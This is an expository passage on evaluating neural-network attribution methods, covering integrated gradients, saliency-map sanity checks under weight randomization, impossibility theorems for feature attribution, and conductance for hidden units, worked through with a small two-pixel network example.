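The 2016 paper compares integrated gradients with the plain gradient in two experiments. In the first, Sundararajan and colleagues ranked the pixels of 150 photographs by each method and blacked out the top 5,000, about 10% of each image, in 50 steps. The network's score fell further when they used the integrated gradients ranking. They warn that the blacked-out images are unnatural, so the score may fall only because they are unlike the images the network was trained on.

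The test may also favour integrated gradients because the formula multiplies by a pixel's distance from black. It therefore tends to rank bright pixels highly, and blacking out a bright pixel changes the image more than blacking out a dark one. A fairer comparison would multiply the plain gradient by the pixel values as well.

The second experiment used 100 photographs in which people had drawn boxes around the objects. The researchers chose photographs where the box covered less than two-thirds of the image and removing its contents lowered the score significantly. In 82 of them, integrated gradients placed a larger share of the attribution inside the box than the plain gradient did, and the average difference was 8.4 percentage points. But a network could also reasonably use the background. For a cabbage butterfly, integrated gradients also highlighted the leaf it was sitting on.

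Sundararajan and colleagues admit that they also judged the method by looking at many pictures, which they call "prone to interpretation and cherry-picking".

### Three questions about one network

A network with two pixels and two hidden units shows how the aims differ:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)
h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)
y = h₁ + h₂

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Which input of length 1 activates h₁ most? | (0.71, 0.71) |
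| Which inputs have the code (3, 0)? | all those with x₁ + x₂ = 3 and x₁ ≤ x₂ |
| Which of these is smallest? | (1.5, 1.5) |
| What is their average, if only (1, 2) and (0, 3) ever occur, equally often? | (0.5, 2.5) |
| How much does each pixel contribute to y at (1, 2)? | (1, 2) |
| How much does each pixel contribute to y at (2, 1)? | (4, 0) |

The first answer comes from activation maximization. It shows that h₁ responds equally to both pixels, but not that the inputs (1, 2), (2, 1) and (3, 0) all give h₁ an activation of 3.

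The next three answers come from inversion. The code determines the sum of the pixels but not their individual values. A search that penalizes large values, as Mahendran and Vedaldi's roughly does, returns (1.5, 1.5). Dosovitskiy and Brox's decoder would return the expected pre-image, (0.5, 2.5). Neither result shows whether the original was (1, 2) or (0, 3), and neither is an input that actually occurs.

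Activation maximization and inversion also leave out how the output uses the hidden units. If we changed the last line of the network to y = h₁ − h₂, the first four answers would stay the same, but the attribution at (2, 1) would change from (4, 0) to (0, 2).

The attributions in the table use a baseline of (0, 0). Along the path to (1, 2), only h₁ is active and the gradient is (1, 1), so the pixels' attributions are 1 and 2. Along the path to (2, 1), both units are active and the gradient is (2, 0), so the attributions are 4 and 0. The activation of h₁ is the same at both inputs, so a pixel's attribution can change while the unit's response stays the same.

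The second pixel has an attribution of zero, but y still depends on it. Raising the pixel from 1 to 4 would raise y from 4 to 6. Changing the baseline to (1, 0) would also change the attribution at (1, 2) from (1, 2) to (0, 1).

### Randomizing the network

If a saliency map stays the same when random numbers replace the network's weights, it can't explain anything the network has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) used this idea to test saliency methods in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They randomized the layers of an ImageNet network one after another, starting with the layer that produces the class scores, and compared the resulting maps with the originals. They also trained smaller networks on shuffled labels and compared their maps with those of networks trained on the correct labels.

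When the researchers randomized the network's weights, the plain gradient's maps changed substantially. So did those of GradCAM, a coarser method that weights the channels of the last convolutional layer by their average gradients. Guided backpropagation's maps stayed nearly the same, which agrees with Nie and colleagues' finding that the method mostly recovers the image. These maps also resembled the output of a simple edge detector, which uses no trained network.

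For integrated gradients, the result depends on whether one keeps the signs of the attributions. The rank correlation with the original map fell to zero almost as soon as the researchers randomized the top layers if they kept the signs, but stayed high if they dropped them. Without signs, a bird in one photograph remained visible after they had randomized several blocks of layers. Adebayo and colleagues explain that the formula multiplies by the pixel values, so the image remains visible in the map even when the gradients are random.

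The group had criticized integrated gradients in an earlier workshop paper, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018). Sundararajan and Taly (2018), in *A Note about*, replied that the high correlation came from ignoring the signs and including black pixels. Nearly 80% of the pixels in a typical MNIST digit are black, so with a black baseline they get an attribution of zero in any network. These shared zeros alone produce a high correlation. Two lists of random positive numbers, with the same half of their entries set to zero, have a rank correlation above 0.8.

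When Sundararajan and Taly left out the black pixels but still ignored the signs, the correlation dropped to about 0.4, roughly what you get by multiplying a digit by two sets of random numbers and correlating the results. Keeping the signs brought the original measure down to zero. The reply shows that the attributions depend on the network's weights, but people could still misread the maps. Someone who sees a bird's outline may take it for an explanation, even if it comes from the photograph. Sundararajan and Taly agree that visualizations need more work, and say they haven't shown that attribution methods are trustworthy.

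The test's result also depends on the data. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) uses images that contain several objects, such as a digit and another shape, where only one object determines the label. On these images, guided backpropagation passed the test as well as the plain gradient did. Its maps highlighted the object that mattered and looked different from those of a random network. Guided backpropagation may therefore have failed in 2018 partly because most of the visible structure in the photographs belonged to the labelled object.

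Researchers still use the test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports that the maps of a vision transformer changed greatly after randomization, and takes this as a sign that the highlighted regions are what the model really sees. That conclusion is too strong, because a method that turned the weights into meaningless noise would also produce different maps after randomization. Passing the test is therefore only weak evidence for a method for explaining what a network has learned, although failing it is good evidence against one.

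### What an attribution can't tell you

People often read a positive attribution as a sign that raising a pixel's value would raise the score. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that this can fail badly. Three functions of one input show the problem, with a baseline of 0 and an input of 2:

| Function | Output at 0 | Output at 2 | Attribution | Effect of raising the input slightly from 2 |
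|---|---|---|---|---|
| x/2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | output rises |
| 1 − ReLU(1 − x) | 0 | 1 | 1 | no change |
| 2x up to x = 1, then 3 − x | 0 | 1 | 1 | output falls |

Completeness requires all three attributions to be 1, because the output rises by 1 from the baseline. The attribution therefore doesn't distinguish the functions, although the plain gradient does.

The theorem covers any method that is complete and linear. Linear means that if the output is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature's attribution depends only on its own function. Integrated gradients qualifies, and so does SHAP, a popular method that averages over combinations of features. Suppose you use such a method to decide whether raising a feature would raise or lower the output. Let p be your worst-case chance of being right when the output would rise, and q your worst-case chance when it would fall. Then p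 + q can't exceed 1, which you could achieve by tossing a coin.

The proof assumes that the network could be any of a rich class of functions and that the baseline lies outside the range of changes you care about. Bilodeau and colleagues can then change the function between the baseline and that range, as in the table, to give the attribution any value they like. Trained networks might not behave as badly as these worst cases, so they also tested networks trained on five tabular datasets and three image datasets. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. The plain gradient and other local methods sometimes did much better on tabular data, but every method was close to guessing on images.

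The image result is less damaging than it sounds because the test treated each pixel as a separate feature, while people usually look at whole regions of a saliency map. A method could be useless for single pixels but still highlight the right region. Integrated gradients account for the change in the model's output between the baseline and the image, as intended, but the theorem is a reason not to use them to predict what would happen if the image changed further.

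Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what you want to know, then testing it by running the network on altered inputs. For a ten-pixel watermark, they estimate that about 20,000 runs would detect a relevant sensitivity more than 90% of the time without false alarms, provided the network's output can't change too abruptly.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) argues that the problem is worse, since attributing to single features can fail even for very simple functions when the features are correlated. It proposes attributing to groups of features instead. Sundararajan and colleagues had already listed correlated features as a limitation in 2016, and had also noted that separate scores can't represent how features act together.

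### Attributing a prediction to hidden units

Attribution can also stop at a hidden layer. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, point out that activation maximization indicates what a unit does but not how much the unit matters to a prediction. Their measure, conductance, is the part of a pixel's integrated gradient that passes through a chosen unit h:

Condᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ (∂F/∂h) · (∂h/∂xᵢ) dα

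Both derivatives are taken along the same line from the baseline to the image. Adding up the values for all the pixels gives the unit's total conductance, and the totals for all the units in a layer add up to F(x) − F(x′). In the two-pixel network, conductance explains the puzzling attribution of (4, 0) at the input (2, 1):

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through h₁ | 2 | 1 | 3 |
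| Through h₂ | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| Attribution | 4 | 0 | 4 |

The second pixel gets zero because it raises h₁ by as much as it lowers h₂.

Dhamdhere and colleagues tested conductance on GoogLeNet by removing the channels with the highest conductance for each of 100 photographs. The layers they studied had 5,484 channels, and removing an average of 3.7 was enough to change the predicted label. Only three photographs needed more than ten removed. The label changes as soon as another class has a higher score, so this result doesn't mean that four channels produce the whole prediction.

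They also compared conductance with the drop in the score when they removed one channel at a time. The correlation was 0.79, but a simpler measure, the gradient times the activation, reached 0.92. They argue that this test favours the simpler measure because removing a single channel resembles computing a gradient. Conductance did better when they used each measure to select channels for distinguishing five classes. Averaged over four sets of classes, a simple classifier was 69% accurate with five channels selected by conductance and 57% accurate with five selected by the gradient times the activation. With 20 channels, the figures were 88% and 84%.

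Conductance can also help show what a channel does. One channel had high conductance for several photographs with different labels, and the pixels it used showed glare. Another used pixels in red regions. These descriptions, like Zeiler and Fergus's, are based on a few images and the researchers' judgement.

Computing conductance was slow at first, so the group used only 100 photographs. In *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018) showed how to compute a unit's total conductance faster, without computing each pixel's share. The total depends only on how the unit's activation changes along the path and on the output's gradient with respect to that activation. *Which Neurons Matter in IR?* (2024) uses this version to find the important neurons in a text-retrieval network.
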